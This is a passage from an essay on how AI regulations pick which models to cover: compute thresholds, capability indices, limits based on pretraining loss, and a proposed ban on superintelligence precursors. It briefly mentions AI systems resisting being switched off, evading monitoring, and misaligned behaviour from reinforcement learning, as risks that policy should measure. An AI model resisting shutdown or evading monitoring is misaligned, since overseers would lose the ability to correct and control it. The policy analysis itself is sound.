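Biological models need a lower compute threshold because they can become very good with much less training. GPT-3, which could write fluent paragraphs but was not much use for serious work, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. ESM3, a leading protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have been about 100 times too high to cover ESM3. The order's lower threshold in effect accounts for the fact that a narrow model can be important with an amount of training that would leave a general model mediocre.

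| Rule | Must the model be general? | Compute line | A virus-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Yes | 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Not if trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ for those models, 10²⁶ for others | Covered |

Even the lower threshold was crude. It would have covered a large model useful only for breeding wheat but missed AlphaFold 2, which took an estimated 3 × 10²¹ operations to train. It would almost certainly also have missed the drug-discovery software that proposed thousands of poisons, because that software was small and worked on chemicals.

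Compute thresholds still have advantages. A developer can roughly estimate how much compute a model will need before training it, when there is no model to test yet. The figure is also fairly easy to check, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies a lot of paperwork. Compute made sense as a first screen while the most dangerous models were also those that took the most compute to train.

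### A line that frontier models can pass under

That assumption began to look doubtful in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Anthropic said that these included models that had advanced the frontier.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figures include the later stages of training. The post calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply notes that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

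A model below California's computing threshold is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, whatever it can do. The law counts the computing used for an original model together with any later training built on it, so a series of upgrades could cross the threshold. It also requires state officials to review the definitions every year, starting in 2027. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months, which would put it below Europe's threshold as well.

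Anthropic revealed these figures during an argument about a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but objects that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

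His figures support the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives these figures and two further objections. Companies could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker, and a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

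Kaplan also wants companies to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are specific dangers, but overall capability is an aggregate measure. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that Epoch AI's own version combines 37 benchmarks. Anthropic's version puts internal and public tests on a common scale, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

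The method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a single ability for each model:

expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If every benchmark had the same α and D, the best-fitting C would depend only on the model's average score. System A, which scores 95 in one domain and low in the other three, would then rank below System B, which scores 60 in every domain. The real index is more complex, but it is still a compensatory rule.

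Real models show the effect on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models have usually been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their overall score suggests. Regulators can use such a score to judge roughly how advanced a model is, which they can no longer do reliably from the number of training operations. Using it to rule out a particular danger would be a mistake.

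### Banning the precursors

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Superintelligence requires breadth, but if the list of precursors is read as requiring any one trait rather than all of them, a single trait is enough for a system to be banned.

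Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. Any ban that applies to systems with just one of several listed traits is open to this objection. Adding a trait can only make more systems illegal, and if one trait is defined broadly enough to include existing chatbots, the ban covers them however carefully the drafters defined the others.

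The sponsors regard the danger as urgent. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). There is also a practical case for banning precursors, because a law that applied only once a superintelligent system existed would come too late if the system could resist being switched off. Anyone who thinks missing such a danger would be vastly worse than wrongly banning a useful system should favour a ban even if the danger is unlikely.

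But a ban is much more restrictive than a safeguard. When Opus 5.5 reached CB-1, Anthropic restricted some biology requests but still sold the model. A list of traits broad enough for deciding which models to test is probably too broad for deciding what to outlaw. The drafters could raise the threshold for each trait, or ban only combinations of traits that make up a complete threat.

Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. This ban would replace the list with a single capability. It would still need a threshold for how much help from AI is too much, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

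### Matching the rule to the purpose

Much of the argument about whether to judge AI by its peak comes from people using one rule for several different jobs.

| Purpose | Suitable rule | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering safeguards | Disjunctive | Whether the model and its likely users can complete any one threat |
| Forecasting economic growth | Compensatory, with slow tasks counting heavily | The share of work AI can do and how much the remaining work limits output |
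| Judging job replacement | Conjunctive for the whole job | Every task the employer can't drop or give to someone else |
| Declaring AGI | Conjunctive | Whether the model reaches the human level in every domain the definition includes |

A peak-based rule is right for safeguards because one dangerous capability is enough to cause harm. The three companies' frameworks mostly follow this rule. The main gap in the laws is that a specialised model can be extremely dangerous and still not qualify for examination. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding a short list of specialised domains, as the 2023 order did for biology, without regulating harmless systems such as chess programs.

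Forecasts of economic growth need a measure of breadth, because the tasks AI can't do limit the benefit of the ones it can. A general index is a reasonable place to start, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does. The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 may therefore represent a larger or smaller improvement than the next 15.5 points, and a straight line on a chart of the index doesn't imply steady growth in anything people buy.

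A conjunctive rule, under which AI must be able to do every task in a job to replace it, can show whether an occupation will disappear, but it is a poor guide to how many people will still work in it. Suppose AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, and those nine take up 80 percent of the working day. The job survives because somebody still has to do the tenth task. But one person can now do the work of five, so if customers want no more of the product, four out of five workers are no longer needed. If lower prices make customers want five times as much, nobody loses their job.

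Declaring AGI is the one purpose for which a peak in a single capability is irrelevant, because "general" requires breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and many colleagues, divides human cognition into ten areas worth 10 percent each. It gives GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. The total is an average, but a model can reach 100 percent only by getting full marks in every area. A model that was perfect in nine areas but could form no lasting memories would score 90 percent and would not be AGI, though it might still be able to help someone start an epidemic.
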